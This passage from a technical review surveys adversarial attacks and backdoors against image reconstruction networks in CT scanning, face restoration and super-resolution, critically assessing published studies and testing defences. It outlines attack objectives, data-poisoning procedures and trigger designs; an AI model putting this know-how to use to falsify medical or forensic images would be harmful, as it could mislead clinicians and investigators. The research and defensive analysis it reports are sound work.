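A typical pixel inside the nodule area was wrong by about 7% of the brightness range with total variation and 12% with learned primal-dual. Five of the methods lost less than half a decibel outside that area. Learned primal-dual was harder to control, and the rest of its image fell to 25.72 dB at the 5% limit. In the 1% attack, the normal and attacked sinograms matched at about 55 dB, so the perturbation's mean squared size was roughly a thirtieth of that in the whole-image attack.

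The choice of classifier matters because an attack can fool an ordinary classifier without visibly changing the image. In *No Surprises* (2020), a lung-nodule network gave random noise average scores mostly below 0.22, but patches of pure adversarial noise scored 0.87 and 0.90. If such a network's prediction flipped, that would be almost no evidence that the nodule looked different in the reconstruction. Gandikota and colleagues therefore used a classifier trained on adversarial examples, which resists these attacks better, so the attack had to alter the nodule's appearance to change the classifier's prediction.

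That classifier came from *Explorable Data Consistent CT Reconstruction* (Dröge, Bahat and colleagues, 2022). It was trained on the average ratings of four radiologists, who judged on a five-point scale how likely each nodule was to be malignant. Its "malignant" output therefore means that a nodule looks suspicious in one slice, not that cancer has been diagnosed.

A flipped prediction also does not show that a radiologist's diagnosis would change. The attack counts as a success even if the classifier's score moves only from 0.49 to 0.51, and a search that stops at the first flip will tend to find such borderline cases. No radiologist assessed the attacked images. In practice, a radiologist would also look at the neighbouring slices and any earlier scans, so an attacker would have to change the nodule consistently through the whole volume, which this experiment did not attempt. Gandikota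 and colleagues note that preliminary tests by Genzel and colleagues had found networks largely resistant to targeted changes. The new attack was easier in one respect, because any change that crossed the classifier's threshold was enough.

### Wrong images that fit the measurements

Under the 5% attack, learned primal-dual's average PSNR was 0.36 dB, so the typical pixel error was almost the full brightness range. Yet these images matched the attacked sinograms at 28.7 dB. The network had produced an image full of errors that alternated between too bright and too dark, and such errors largely cancel in the totals that make up a sinogram.

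Gandikota and colleagues conclude that the attacks do not heavily affect data consistency, but this holds better for some methods than others. Learned primal-dual's normal images matched their sinograms at 36.46 dB. Under attack this fell to 28.7 dB, or about six times as much squared mismatch, which someone who knew the scanner's noise level could notice. *Quantitative Comparison of Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction Methods*, which also used LoDoPaB, recommends taking the type and level of noise into account in such checks. FBP-Unet is more worrying because the 1% attack reduced its images' accuracy by 17 dB, while their match with the sinogram fell only from 36.47 to 35.71 dB.

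The localised attack left even less trace. The images of altered nodules that total variation reconstructed matched the unattacked sinograms at 36.48 dB, compared with 36.52 dB for the normal images. An image with the wrong nodule therefore fits the patient's true measurements almost as well as one with the right nodule, and the attack only has to move the reconstruction from one to the other.

Dröge and colleagues had already shown this ambiguity without attacking anything. They left the sinogram as it was and searched directly for an image that fitted it and that the classifier would give a chosen malignancy score. In simplified form, they minimised

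‖Ax − y‖² / n + λ|C(crop(x)) − m|

where n is the number of readings, m is the chosen score from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant), and λ sets the balance. The full version replaces the absolute difference with a smoother function, averages the classifier's score over rotated and rescaled copies of the nodule, and adds a total variation penalty. These additions make it harder for the search to satisfy the classifier with an unnatural pattern.

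The attack pushed 100 nodules as far as possible towards the opposite class. With 50 angles, the average malignancy score fell to 0.003 for nodules that had looked malignant and rose to 0.960 for those that had looked benign. The attack was weaker with 360 angles because the additional data leave less freedom to change the nodule. The averages reached only 0.526 and 0.802, and the images also fitted the data less well. For the nodules that had looked malignant, the mismatch was about 30 times as large as with 50 angles.

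The extreme scores overstate how many realistic alternatives there are. In one example with 50 angles, the nodule originally scored 0.2, and images with a target score of 0.5 or more had unnatural black areas around the nodule. Shifting the score by about 0.1 in either direction gave realistic images in which the nodule still looked clearly different. In another case, a nodule almost disappeared.

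Gandikota's attack succeeded every time even with 1,000 angles, probably partly because it only had to flip the prediction, not reach an extreme score. The low photon count also matters, since different images can fit the same noisy readings even when there are many readings. Both teams see a use for this ambiguity, which is that a doctor could ask for the most and least worrying images that fit a scan. If even the most worrying image looks healthy, that is better evidence of health than a single healthy-looking reconstruction.

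### Limited-angle scans and combined methods

Some scanners, particularly those with a C-shaped arm, cannot rotate all the way around the patient, which causes artefacts in the reconstructed image. In *Some Investigations on Robustness of Deep Learning in Limited Angle Tomography*, Huang, Würfl and colleagues (2018) studied a U-Net that removes these artefacts. They simulated scans over 120°, trained the network on 221 slices from 17 patients, and added an artificial lesion with a radius of 3 mm to another patient's scan.

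Without noise, the U-Net showed the lesion clearly. Ordinary simulated photon noise, with no attacker, made the lesion almost vanish and shifted the patient's skin up to 1 cm from its true position, although the image looked free of artefacts. Retraining the network on noisy data brought the lesion back, but blurred.

The retrained network still failed under a targeted attack that changed the rough image the U-Net receives rather than the sinogram. The attacker would therefore need access to the software between the two stages of reconstruction. The attack searched for changes that would make the network's output match its own reconstruction of the patient without the lesion. To keep the search from erasing the lesion from the input, Huang and colleagues penalised changes inside a 15 × 15 pixel patch around it 100 times as heavily as changes elsewhere. The lesion remained visible in the perturbed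 input but disappeared from the output of both the original and the retrained network. A U-Net computes each pixel from a wide surrounding area, so changes outside the patch could remove the lesion inside it.

The test covered one lesion in one patient, and the researchers thought such perturbations unlikely to arise in clinical use. The failure under ordinary noise is more relevant in practice. A follow-up by Huang, Preuhs and colleagues (2020) showed both missed and invented lesions in learned CT reconstructions. However, *Robustness of data-driven approaches in limited angle tomography* (2024) gives a mathematical explanation of why learned methods can be robust in this kind of scan, so missing angles do not make every network unreliable.

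In *Stabilizing deep tomographic reconstruction*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2022) attacked ACID, a system designed to withstand perturbations. ACID runs a reconstruction network, simplifies the image with a step that favours sparsity, compares the sinogram this image would produce with the measured one, and feeds the difference back into the network. It repeats this cycle several times. Later steps might remove the damage from an attack on the network alone, so Wu and colleagues backpropagated through the whole cycle to search for a perturbation that would change the final image.

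They report that ACID remained stable. The test was the right one in principle, but the supporting evidence is less complete than that conclusion suggests. In 500 pairs of simulated CT images, the output changed by at most 0.229 times the change in the true image, but the changes to the true image were random noise, a much easier test than an attack. This ratio compares one image change with another, so it can't be used to rank ACID against Gandikota's six methods. The mathematical argument for ACID's convergence also relies on approximations, such as treating a plain back projection as the inverse of the forward model.

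### Denoising and diffusion models

Many networks for low-dose CT work as denoisers, so attacks on ordinary image denoisers are relevant to them. *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* (Ning, Sun et al., 2023) presents an attack that succeeded against all the deep denoisers tested while leaving the statistical distribution of the noise almost unchanged. An inspector who checked only whether the noise looked normal would probably miss it. But CT noise has a different structure from noise in a photograph, so the success rate may not carry over to CT.

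Gandikota and colleagues left out generative models, including diffusion models, because attacking them would have taken too much computation. In an MRI experiment by Han and colleagues, perturbations made for other networks also damaged a diffusion model's images, which suggests a way to attack these models with less computation. This could plausibly work for CT as well, because perturbations transfer strongly between CT methods.

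An attacker may be able to cause harm without altering the reconstruction. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks on a network that judges CT image quality to help choose scanner settings. If such a network gave misleading scores, a hospital could adopt a poor scanning protocol, which would affect every patient scanned with it.

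## Attacks on enhanced faces and surveillance images

An investigator with a poor photograph of a suspect may enhance it before showing it to a witness or submitting it to face recognition software. If someone slightly alters the photograph before enhancement, the enhanced face can gain features that affect the identification, even though the altered photograph still looks normal. In laboratory tests, researchers have used such attacks to change the apparent gender or age of restored faces and to change a digit in an enlarged picture.

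### Changing apparent gender and age

Ohayon and colleagues attacked such a chain to test whether the instability in their theorem could do practical harm. They took the first 1,000 faces in CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity portraits, shrank each to 32 × 32 pixels and added noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels out of 255. GFPGAN restored the faces to 512 × 512 pixels, and a classifier labelled each restored face male or female.

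The attack aimed for the label "female". For each small photograph y, the researchers searched for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise log p(female | f(y + δ)), with no pixel changing by more than 16 grey levels

where f is GFPGAN and p is the probability that a gender classifier gives to the restored face. The search took 100 gradient steps. An attack can exploit quirks of the classifier that guides it, so the researchers scored the results with a different one.

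They repeated the attack on RRDB, a network they had trained on the same images and simulated damage as GFPGAN, but only to minimise pixel error. RRDB produces blurrier, less realistic faces than GFPGAN. The table gives the share of faces that the second classifier labelled female.

| Restorer | Original portraits | Normal restoration | Restoration after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFPGAN | 61.2% | 63.3% | 72.2% |
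| RRDB | 61.2% | 59.1% | 56.9% |

In the published examples, the faces GFPGAN produces under attack have new make-up and jewellery, while the small photographs look almost unchanged. RRDB's faces hardly changed, and the share labelled female even fell. Ohayon and colleagues suspect that the classifiers are unstable on faces they find ambiguous, so the attack probably had no effect on RRDB, despite the fall.

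The more realistic restorer was easier to manipulate, as the tradeoff between realism and stability predicts. But GFPGAN and RRDB also differ in architecture, so realism alone may not explain the difference.

The shift for GFPGAN was modest, a net 89 faces out of 1,000, or about a quarter of the 367 that the classifier had labelled male after normal restoration. The perturbation was also fairly large, with a limit of 16 grey levels per pixel. That limit exceeds the typical size of the noise already in the photographs, whereas the same team's tests of super-resolution models allowed only one grey level.

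The experiment provides little evidence about how the attack affects identity. The researchers did not check whether an attacked face still matched the person in the portrait, or try to make it match a specific other person. They also did not ask people to judge the faces. A man whose restored face gains lipstick might still be recognisable to a witness or to face recognition software.

In a second experiment, the attack targeted the category "70 or older", and another program estimated the faces' ages. The average estimate rose from 32.3 to 38.8 for GFPGAN's faces, some of which gained wrinkles, and from 30.0 to 33.9 for RRDB's. GFPGAN was again more vulnerable, but the gap between the two restorers was much less clear than in the gender test. The oldest attacked face was estimated at 66, below the target.

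An attacker could also target one group of people. Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, attacked RestoreFormer++, another face restorer, to make young faces look over 70. They used synthetic portraits made by editing CelebA-HQ faces into Asian and non-Asian versions. An existing fairness test, which checks whether the restorer preserves each group's ethnicity equally often, missed the attack on the non-Asian faces because their apparent ethnicity had not changed. A test comparing the overall statistics of each group's restored and true faces detected it.

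### Earlier attacks on super-resolution

The search procedure in these experiments came from *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, by Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019). They attacked eight neural networks that enlarge photographs fourfold, looking for the perturbation that changed the output most. When each pixel value could change by at most 8 grey levels, the peak signal-to-noise ratio between normal and attacked images for one network, EDSR, was 41.37 dB for the inputs but only 17.05 dB for the outputs on a small test set, a roughly 270-fold increase in squared error. Bicubic interpolation, a classical method that computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours, gave less detailed images but was much more stable.

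Choi and colleagues also provide a cleaner test of the effect of realism. ESRGAN and RRDB have the same structure, but only ESRGAN was trained with a GAN loss. On 100 photographs, attacks designed for each network reduced the match between its normal and attacked outputs to 9.57 dB for ESRGAN and 14.59 dB for RRDB. ESRGAN's output also changed more when both networks received the same perturbed photographs, computed for a third network, CARN. ESRGAN scored 15.24 dB and RRDB 22.15 dB, so the difference does not come from the attack search happening to work better on ESRGAN.

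A single universal perturbation was nearly as damaging as perturbations computed for each photograph. In another test, altering only the central quarter of each image also caused damage outside that area, as in the CT attack that erased a lesion. This damage was worst with ESRGAN. An attacker might therefore affect part of a face without changing the pixels that show it.

Choi and colleagues also tried to make enlarged images show content they had chosen. They perturbed a video frame of a man with open eyes so that its enlargement would resemble a neighbouring frame in which his eyes were half closed. Ten of 20 observers saw closed eyes in the result. In a photograph of a score card, they changed an 87 into an 89, and all 20 observers read it as 89. Both attacks were limited to changes of 16 grey levels. Each was demonstrated only once, so a success rate can't be estimated.

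### Enlarged text and number plates

Newer super-resolution networks can enlarge a photograph by any factor because they represent it as a continuous surface and can compute the colour at any point. Choi's attack requires a lot of computation on these networks because it uses every output pixel, and a thirtyfold enlargement has 900 of them for each input pixel. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by sampling only four random points for each input pixel. The attack maximises the change at those points and the contrast between neighbouring points. Maximising the contrast makes the perturbation transfer slightly better to other networks.

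On 100 photographs, the normal and attacked inputs to LIIF, a network that enlarges images, had a similarity of 38.36 dB, where higher values mean a closer match. The similarity between the enlarged images was only 17.85 dB at a factor of 2 and 17.75 dB at a factor of 30, so one perturbation worked across the whole range. In a survey of 60 people, respondents preferred the normal small photograph in 27% of comparisons and the attacked one in 29%, and could not decide in the rest. After enlargement, they preferred the normal version in 84% of comparisons.

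The researchers then ran recognition software on the enlarged images. Its accuracy was as follows.

| Task | Small photograph | Enlarged normally | Enlarged after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in photographs | 42.5% | 43.4% | 26.4% |
| Detecting faces | 56.3% | 77.0% | 20.0% |
| Reading house numbers | 54.3% | 55.2% | 25.0% |

Enlargement helped a lot with finding faces but added less than one percentage point for text and house numbers, so an operator reading text would have accepted the risk of attack for almost no gain. Huang and colleagues did not run the software on attacked photographs that had not been enlarged, so the perturbation may have confused the software directly as well as through the enlargement.

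These results are also relevant to number plates, which are short strings of characters in often blurry images. The attack made house numbers harder to read, and the same effect on a plate would hide the vehicle's identity. The change from 87 to 89 is more worrying, because one wrong character can identify someone else's car. But number-plate systems often know the permitted formats and may have several video frames to compare, so the failure rates for house numbers may not apply to plates.

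### Wrong faces without an attacker

Restoration can change a face even when nobody has tampered with the photograph. PULSE, a program from 2020, became the best-known case when it turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into the face of a white man. PULSE searches the faces that a GAN can generate for one that matches the small photograph when shrunk, so the result can match closely and still show the wrong person. *Improving the Fairness of Deep Generative Models without Retraining* (2020) gives examples of PULSE changing a person's apparent gender or race, or altering their glasses.

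Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, measured how often this happens. They enlarged 1,400 faces, 200 from each of seven racial categories, from 16 × 16 to 128 × 128 pixels. They trained each method twice, once on a balanced collection and once on one in which more than 80% of the faces were labeled "White", as is common in large face datasets. A classifier then assigned a racial category to each enlarged face. The table gives the share of faces whose category changed.

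| Method | How it works | Mostly white training data | Balanced training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | Search through a GAN's faces | 65% | 59% |
| pSp | GAN in one pass | 56% | 37% |
| fair-pSp | pSp with training changes to reduce bias | 46% | 30% |
| DDRM | Diffusion | 68% | 36% |
| Posterior Sampling | Gradual sampling, related to diffusion | 33% | 31% |

With the mostly white training data, every method preserved white faces well and made most of its errors on the other groups. Balanced data helped, but even the better methods changed about a third of the categories. Some of these changes are probably the classifier's mistakes, since it is only about 71% accurate on ordinary photographs. The researchers reduced this problem by testing only on faces that the classifier had labelled correctly before shrinking. The test was also severe because the faces were only 16 × 16 pixels, and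 larger faces would leave less room for error.

Face restoration with diffusion models still has trouble preserving identity. *DiffusionReward* (2025) lists this among the weaknesses of diffusion-based methods, and *Unlocking the Potential of Diffusion Priors in Blind Face Restoration* (2025) finds that earlier diffusion methods lose the details that distinguish one face from another. Both papers propose improvements. *FaceMe* (2025) guides the restoration with other photographs of the same person. This suits family photographs, but in an investigation, using a suspect's photograph as the guide would make the restored face look more like the suspect, even if the original picture showed someone else.

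dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models*, take the extra information from the surveillance footage itself. Their program combines facial features from several poor images of one person, generates two enlarged faces and averages them. This avoids using a suspect's photograph, but it only works if all the frames show the same person.

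The problem is worst when part of the face is hidden. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) studied the use of chatbots to "unmask" people, after internet users had misidentified a masked US federal agent this way. They gave ChatGPT and Gemini photographs of 91 US senators in medical masks, then used face recognition software to compare the generated faces with the senators' official portraits, scoring similarity from −1 to 1. Two photographs of the same person averaged 0.71 and photographs of different people 0.04, while the generated faces averaged 0.41 with ChatGPT and 0.37 with Gemini. In 100 attempts on one senator, ChatGPT's scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54.

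With scores in this middle range, a search of a large database either returns many wrong candidates or misses many of the right people. At a threshold that accepts one wrong pair in 100, the software missed 8.1% of the unmasked senators, but a search of a million faces would return about 10,000 wrong candidates. A threshold that accepts one wrong pair in a million would return about one wrong candidate, but the software missed 52.3% of the senators at that setting. The results may be worse for people who are not famous, because the chatbots could have learned the senators' faces in training.

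### Enhancement before face recognition

An enhanced face may still be easier for software to recognise than the original poor image. Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026) tested this on real footage from an indoor security camera in *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*. Software picked the closest match for each of 1,581 poor images of 130 people from a gallery of good photographs, and was right 62.60% of the time without enhancement.

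| Enhancement | Accuracy as published | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|
| CodeFormer | 57.69% | 59.20% |
| RestoreFormer++ | 59.46% | 67.49% |
| PiSA-SR (diffusion) | 64.77% | 67.81% |
| TSD-SR (diffusion) | 64.45% | 70.08% |

As published, the two older restorers made recognition worse, while the diffusion models helped slightly, each adding about 30 correct matches. Further training on artificially damaged photographs raised accuracy for three of the four methods well above that for unenhanced images. Das and colleagues state that they split the collection by person, but they also count training images from all 223 people in it, so it is unclear whether some people appeared in both training and testing. If they did, the gains may be smaller for people not seen in training. Training directly on the poor camera images mostly failed, and recognition accuracy with TSD-SR fell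 to 33.33%.

*Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (Ugail, Alawar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Bradford and Dubai Police, reports a much larger benefit, with a diffusion model raising recognition accuracy from 29.1% to 84.5%. The researchers artificially damaged good photographs, usually in one way at a time, whereas real footage combines blur, noise, compression and awkward angles. The paper describes 24,000 recognition attempts on 3,000 people, yet the accuracy for every type of damage is a multiple of 1/21, which suggests that each figure may come from only 21 images. For both reasons, the result from real cameras is a better guide to what an investigator can expect.

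### From test images to casework

In a real investigation, an attacker would need access to the image file between recording and enhancement. Someone who supplies the footage, or handles it before the examiner does, might have that access. Knowledge of the software is a smaller obstacle, since anyone can download GFPGAN's code and parameters, and perturbations made for one network often affect others.

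The perturbation would also have to survive any processing before the image reaches the restorer. Real footage is often compressed, cropped and resized, whereas the experiments fed the altered pixels straight into the restorer. When Choi and colleagues shrank attacked photographs by one pixel and then enlarged them to their original size, the match between EDSR's normal and attacked outputs improved from 16.14 to 25.01 dB. Ordinary processing may therefore weaken an attack that does not account for it.

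The research literature appears to document no adversarial attack on image enhancement in a real investigation. Such an attack could be hard to recognise, because a restoration model can produce an equally convincing wrong face from an unaltered photograph.

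## Tampered restoration models and training data

An attacker who changes measurements needs access to every scan or photograph they want to falsify. Tampering with the restoration model takes more preparation, but the fault affects everyone who uses that model. Developers often give attackers the opportunity by downloading pretrained networks, paying others to fine-tune them, or training on public image collections.

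A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern that the attacker adds to a photograph. Other tampered models need no trigger and misbehave on a whole class of ordinary inputs, such as every picture of a military aircraft. Testing with ordinary aircraft pictures is enough to expose this class-wide fault, but it will not expose a backdoor unless one of the pictures happens to contain the trigger. A backdoor is therefore harder to detect, but the attacker also needs access to the input when they want to use it.

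### A model that fails on one class

Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, built a class-wide fault into three super-resolution networks. Their method, AdvSR, targets systems in which a network enlarges a picture and a classifier then labels it. The attacker chooses a source class, here "war plane", and a target class, here "tractor trailer", and fine-tunes the super-resolution network to minimise

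L = L_label + λL_image

L_label is the classifier's cross-entropy on the enlarged picture, using the true label for every picture except the war planes, which the attacker labels "tractor trailer". The classifier stays fixed, so the super-resolution network can lower this loss only by changing the enlarged pictures. L_image keeps the output close to the true image. It adds up the absolute pixel differences, plus 0.01 times the differences between features that an image-recognition network extracts from the two pictures.

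The two losses can differ greatly in size, so the researchers set λ through a ratio r:

λ = r × (initial L_label / initial L_image)

With r = 1, the image and label terms contribute equally at the start of training. The researchers set r to 0.5 for SRCNN, a small early network, and to 0.05 for the larger EDSR and SwinIR, so for those two the image term started at one twentieth the size of the label term.

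The pictures came from 19 vehicle classes and one strawberry class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers blurred each picture, halved its width and height, and trained the networks to undo this. They used 500 training and 50 test pictures per class, and fine-tuned the YOLOv11 classifier on either five classes or all twenty. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a normal version of each network with L_image alone.

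| Network and number of classes | PSNR, normal / altered (dB) | SSIM, normal / altered | War planes labelled "tractor trailer", normal / altered | War planes given any wrong label, normal / altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN, 5 | 26.59 / 25.99 | 0.85 / 0.81 | 4% / 82% | 4% / 82% |
| EDSR, 5 | 27.50 / 26.31 | 0.85 / 0.82 | 4% / 68% | 4% / 68% |
| SwinIR, 5 | 27.34 / 27.59 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 4% / 80% | 4% / 80% |
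| SRCNN, 20 | 26.12 / 23.44 | 0.84 / 0.74 | 0% / 24% | 12% / 40% |
| EDSR, 20 | 26.85 / 20.33 | 0.85 / 0.51 | 0% / 14% | 10% / 34% |
| SwinIR, 20 | 26.05 / 20.57 | 0.84 / 0.48 | 0% / 26% | 10% / 60% |

With five classes, the altered SwinIR made the classifier assign 40 of the 50 war planes to the chosen class, while 98% of the other vehicles were still labelled correctly. PSNR and SSIM did not fall, so standard image scores would have given no reason to reject the network.

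With twenty classes, the attack was much less precise. Only 13 of the 50 war planes were classified as tractor trailers, although 30 were misclassified in total. SwinIR's squared error rose about 3.5-fold, and the pictures had visible artefacts and distorted colours. War planes made up a smaller share of the larger training set, so the researchers divided r by four to compensate. This gave image fidelity less weight, which probably explains some of the damage.

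Even the successful version deceives software rather than people. In the published five-class examples, the enlarged aircraft still looks like an aircraft, with subtle artefacts along edges and in plain backgrounds. In effect, the altered network adds an adversarial perturbation to its own output.

Duba-Sullivan and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They tested one pair of classes and one classifier. The attacker had access to that classifier during training, so the experiment does not show whether the attack would fool a different one. The researchers used no medical images and tested no defences. In a hospital, a similar attack might cause triage software to miss a disease that a radiologist could still see in the scan, but nobody appears to have tested this.

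### Early backdoors in restoration

Backdoor research began with image classifiers. An attacker added a white patch to some training pictures and changed their labels, so the trained classifier gave the false label to any picture with the patch. Restoration networks learn from pairs of images, one poor and one good, rather than from class labels, so the attacker has to alter the good image as well.

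Taneja, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Backdoor Attack Succeed in Image Reconstruction?*, reported the first evaluation of training-data poisoning against image reconstruction networks. Simple triggers that work on classifiers performed poorly, while a two-level search did significantly better. The inner level trains a network on the poisoned data, and at the outer level the attacker adjusts the poison so that the trained network misbehaves as much as possible.

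Jiang, Li and colleagues extended backdoors to super-resolution and denoising in *I2I Backdoor* (2024). They computed the trigger, a single universal perturbation that pushed a network's output towards a chosen picture, by working through a small set of images one at a time. The chosen picture was a bug unrelated to the input, so a user expecting a restored photograph would know at once that something was wrong.

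*BadRefSR* (2025) describes an attack on reference-based super-resolution, which enlarges an image using detail from a second, sharper photograph. The attacker publishes a poisoned training dataset and waits for a developer to download it, without needing to control the training. The attacker hides the trigger in the reference photograph, so an investigator who enlarged a suspect's face this way would also have to trust the source of that photograph.

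### Poisoned pairs that look normal

A training pair that matches a photograph with a picture of a bug is easy to find by looking through the data. In *BadSR*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) made both images in each poisoned pair look ordinary. The attacker in their scenario uploads a poisoned dataset to a public website without knowing which network a victim will train.

To poison a high-resolution picture h, the attacker looks for a nearby picture h′ that solves

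minimise ‖φ(h′) − φ(t)‖² subject to ‖h′ − h‖ ≤ ε

Here t is the target picture and φ is the list of features that a substitute network extracts. The result should look like h to a person but have features similar to t's when a network processes it. Training on such pictures can then teach a super-resolution network to produce features of t, even though t is not visible in any of them.

The attacker also adds a trigger to the low-resolution picture. To compute it, they search for the perturbation that most damages the enlarged picture produced by a substitute network, with penalties for visible changes. Making a poisoned pair takes about 88 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, most of it spent computing the trigger.

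Poisoning fewer pairs makes the attack harder to discover, so Guo and colleagues chose the pairs that would change the network most during training, as measured by the size of each pair's gradient. A genetic algorithm then improved the selection. Starting from random subsets, it repeatedly combined the highest-scoring ones and made random replacements, with a penalty for larger subsets. For LIIF, the network that can enlarge images by any factor, this selection raised the success rate from 50% to 68% when 5% of the pairs were poisoned. At 10%, the share used in the main tests, the rate rose from 80% to 86%, and at 30% the gain was under two percentage points.

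Guo and colleagues poisoned the DIV2K photograph collection and trained five networks on it to enlarge images fourfold. The attack succeeded on 81% to 90% of triggered pictures from three test collections, while PSNR on normal pictures fell by at most 0.19 dB. They counted an attack as successful if a separate classifier, which was 92% accurate, detected signs of the target picture in the output. They acknowledge that the networks did not reproduce the complete target, so an attacker could not use this method to insert a particular face or number.

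The poisoned pictures also differ from the originals more than the paper suggests. They had a PSNR of 28.97 dB and an SSIM of 0.69 against the originals. That PSNR corresponds to about the same squared error as a good super-resolution network makes on DIV2K. The match is still much closer than in the earlier attack, where the bug pictures reached only 5.25 dB. A person browsing the collection would probably not notice the changes, but a comparison with clean copies would reveal them.

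Guo and colleagues then ran ordinary image classifiers and object detectors on the enlarged pictures. With triggered inputs, the classifiers failed on 67% to 79% of pictures and the detectors on 62% to 70%. With normal inputs, the poisoned networks lowered classification accuracy by 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points.

These results may overstate the backdoor's effect. The trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation, made to damage super-resolution, and such perturbations often transfer between networks. The researchers did not report how an unpoisoned network enlarged the same triggered images, so some of the recognition errors could have occurred without poisoning. There is better evidence that the networks learned hidden behaviour. When the researchers used a plain patch as the trigger, signs of the target still appeared in 80% to 90% of outputs, and a patch is much less likely to produce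 those signs in an unpoisoned network.

### Backdoors in medical imaging

It is unclear whether anyone has demonstrated a backdoor in MRI or CT reconstruction itself. Taneja and colleagues come closest, but they warn of misdiagnoses in their abstract without mentioning either kind of scan. Most medical backdoor research concerns software that interprets finished images. In *FIBA*, for example, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2022) attacked networks that classify skin lesions, outline kidney tumours and detect artefacts in endoscopy.

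In *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, Yang, Chen and colleagues put the trigger into raw scanner data, but the backdoor was still in a classifier. The attacker alters a CT sinogram, filtered back projection turns it into an image, and a network that diagnoses COVID-19 responds to the trace of the trigger. Filtered back projection has no trained parameters that could contain a backdoor.

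It was hard to find a trigger that survived reconstruction without degrading the image. Yang and colleagues first trained a normal classifier. They then used gradients to estimate which values mattered for the diagnosis and which for image quality, and built the trigger from both. They tested it on a public collection of scans from 104 people with COVID-19 and 56 without.

| Trigger | Triggered scans given the chosen diagnosis | PSNR of images (dB) | SSIM of images |
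|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 98.13% | 16.17 | 0.618 |
| Based on the diagnosis alone | 100.00% | 5.31 | 0.047 |
| Based on diagnosis and image quality | 98.38% | 42.00 | 0.979 |

The combined trigger was almost as effective as the crude ones and left hardly any trace in the image. On normal scans, the poisoned classifier was 99.18% accurate, compared with 99.83% for a clean one. Both figures may overstate accuracy on new patients, because the researchers split the data by image, so slices from one person could appear in both the training and test sets.

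Yang and colleagues' procedure also requires the classifier to train on triggered scans, although they write that hackers need scanner access alone. An attacker with access only to the scanner would have to use the kinds of perturbation described in the MRI and CT sections.

A backdoor in the reconstruction network could be more harmful because it could mislead the radiologist as well as the software. A malicious developer might train a network to insert a detail that barely affects the measurements, like the Mickey Mouse in Gottschling and colleagues' experiment, but only when k-space contains a trigger. An unrelated picture, like the bug, would be much harder to insert through an unrolled network because it would not fit the patient's measurements.

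### Testing a downloaded model

Image-quality scores are a poor safeguard against tampering. The altered SwinIR passed them, and *Backdoor Attack against Face Sketch Synthesis* describes a photo-to-sketch network with a backdoor designed to get past common quality measures. A buyer needs to test the restorer together with the software that will use its output.

Testers should also break down the results by class. In the five-class test, the tampered SwinIR model lowers overall accuracy from about 98% to 82%, which is easy to notice. But if a system has 1,000 equally common classes and a tampered restorer ruins one of them, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Testing each class separately would reveal the fault quickly. If 80% of war plane images fail, the chance that five chosen at random all pass is about 0.03%. Averaging can also hide a loss of image quality, since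 a 5 dB loss on one class in twenty lowers the average by only 0.25 dB.

Another easy check is to enlarge the same pictures with bicubic interpolation, which has no trained parameters, and compare the classifier's labels for the two versions. If the classifier labels war planes as tractor trailers only when the network has enlarged them, the network is suspect. Some disagreement is normal because super-resolution can improve recognition.

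Fine-tuning on clean data might remove a hidden behaviour, but Duba-Sullivan and colleagues leave this for future work, and Guo and colleagues did not test it. It may not work well for a network like the altered SwinIR, whose average pixel error was already as low as the normal version's, because further training for image fidelity would probably change it little. Including the classifier in the fine-tuning, with correct labels, would target the fault more directly.

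None of these checks will find a backdoor unless the tester happens to use its trigger. Cleaning the input can destroy some triggers. *Lite-BD* (2026) protects classifiers by shrinking each picture by a random factor, then enlarging it with a pretrained Real-ESRGAN or SwinIR network, which rebuilds natural detail but tends not to rebuild a trigger. The defence relies on the super-resolution network being trustworthy, and AdvSR shows that a downloaded copy may not be.

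### Finding poisoned training data

Guo and colleagues tested two simple defenses on the low-resolution images in their poisoned dataset before training. Reducing the number of brightness levels left the attack's success rate at 70% or more for every network. Stronger JPEG compression gradually weakened the attack, with a large drop for ESRGAN, but strong compression also removes detail that super-resolution needs.

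A developer who knows how the low-resolution pictures were made can do better by discarding them and shrinking the high-resolution pictures again. The high-resolution pictures would still be slightly altered, but the new low-resolution versions would contain no triggers for the network to associate with the alteration. Guo and colleagues did not test this method, which is impossible when both pictures in a pair come from real cameras.

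Two established methods look for poisoned examples in a trained network's activations, the values its inner layers compute for each image. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which activations vary most within each class, then scores each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. Poisoned images should score high. Activation clustering uses the activations to split each class's images into two groups and flags the smaller group if it is suspiciously small.

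*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested both methods, and a score combining them, on small chest X-rays for diagnosing pneumonia and on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday pictures in ten classes. The trigger was a white 3 × 3 pixel square, and the backdoor worked on at least 91% of triggered pictures in every setting. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a poisoned picture scores higher than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

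| Pictures and share poisoned | Spectral AUROC | Poisoned pictures caught by clustering | Combined AUROC |
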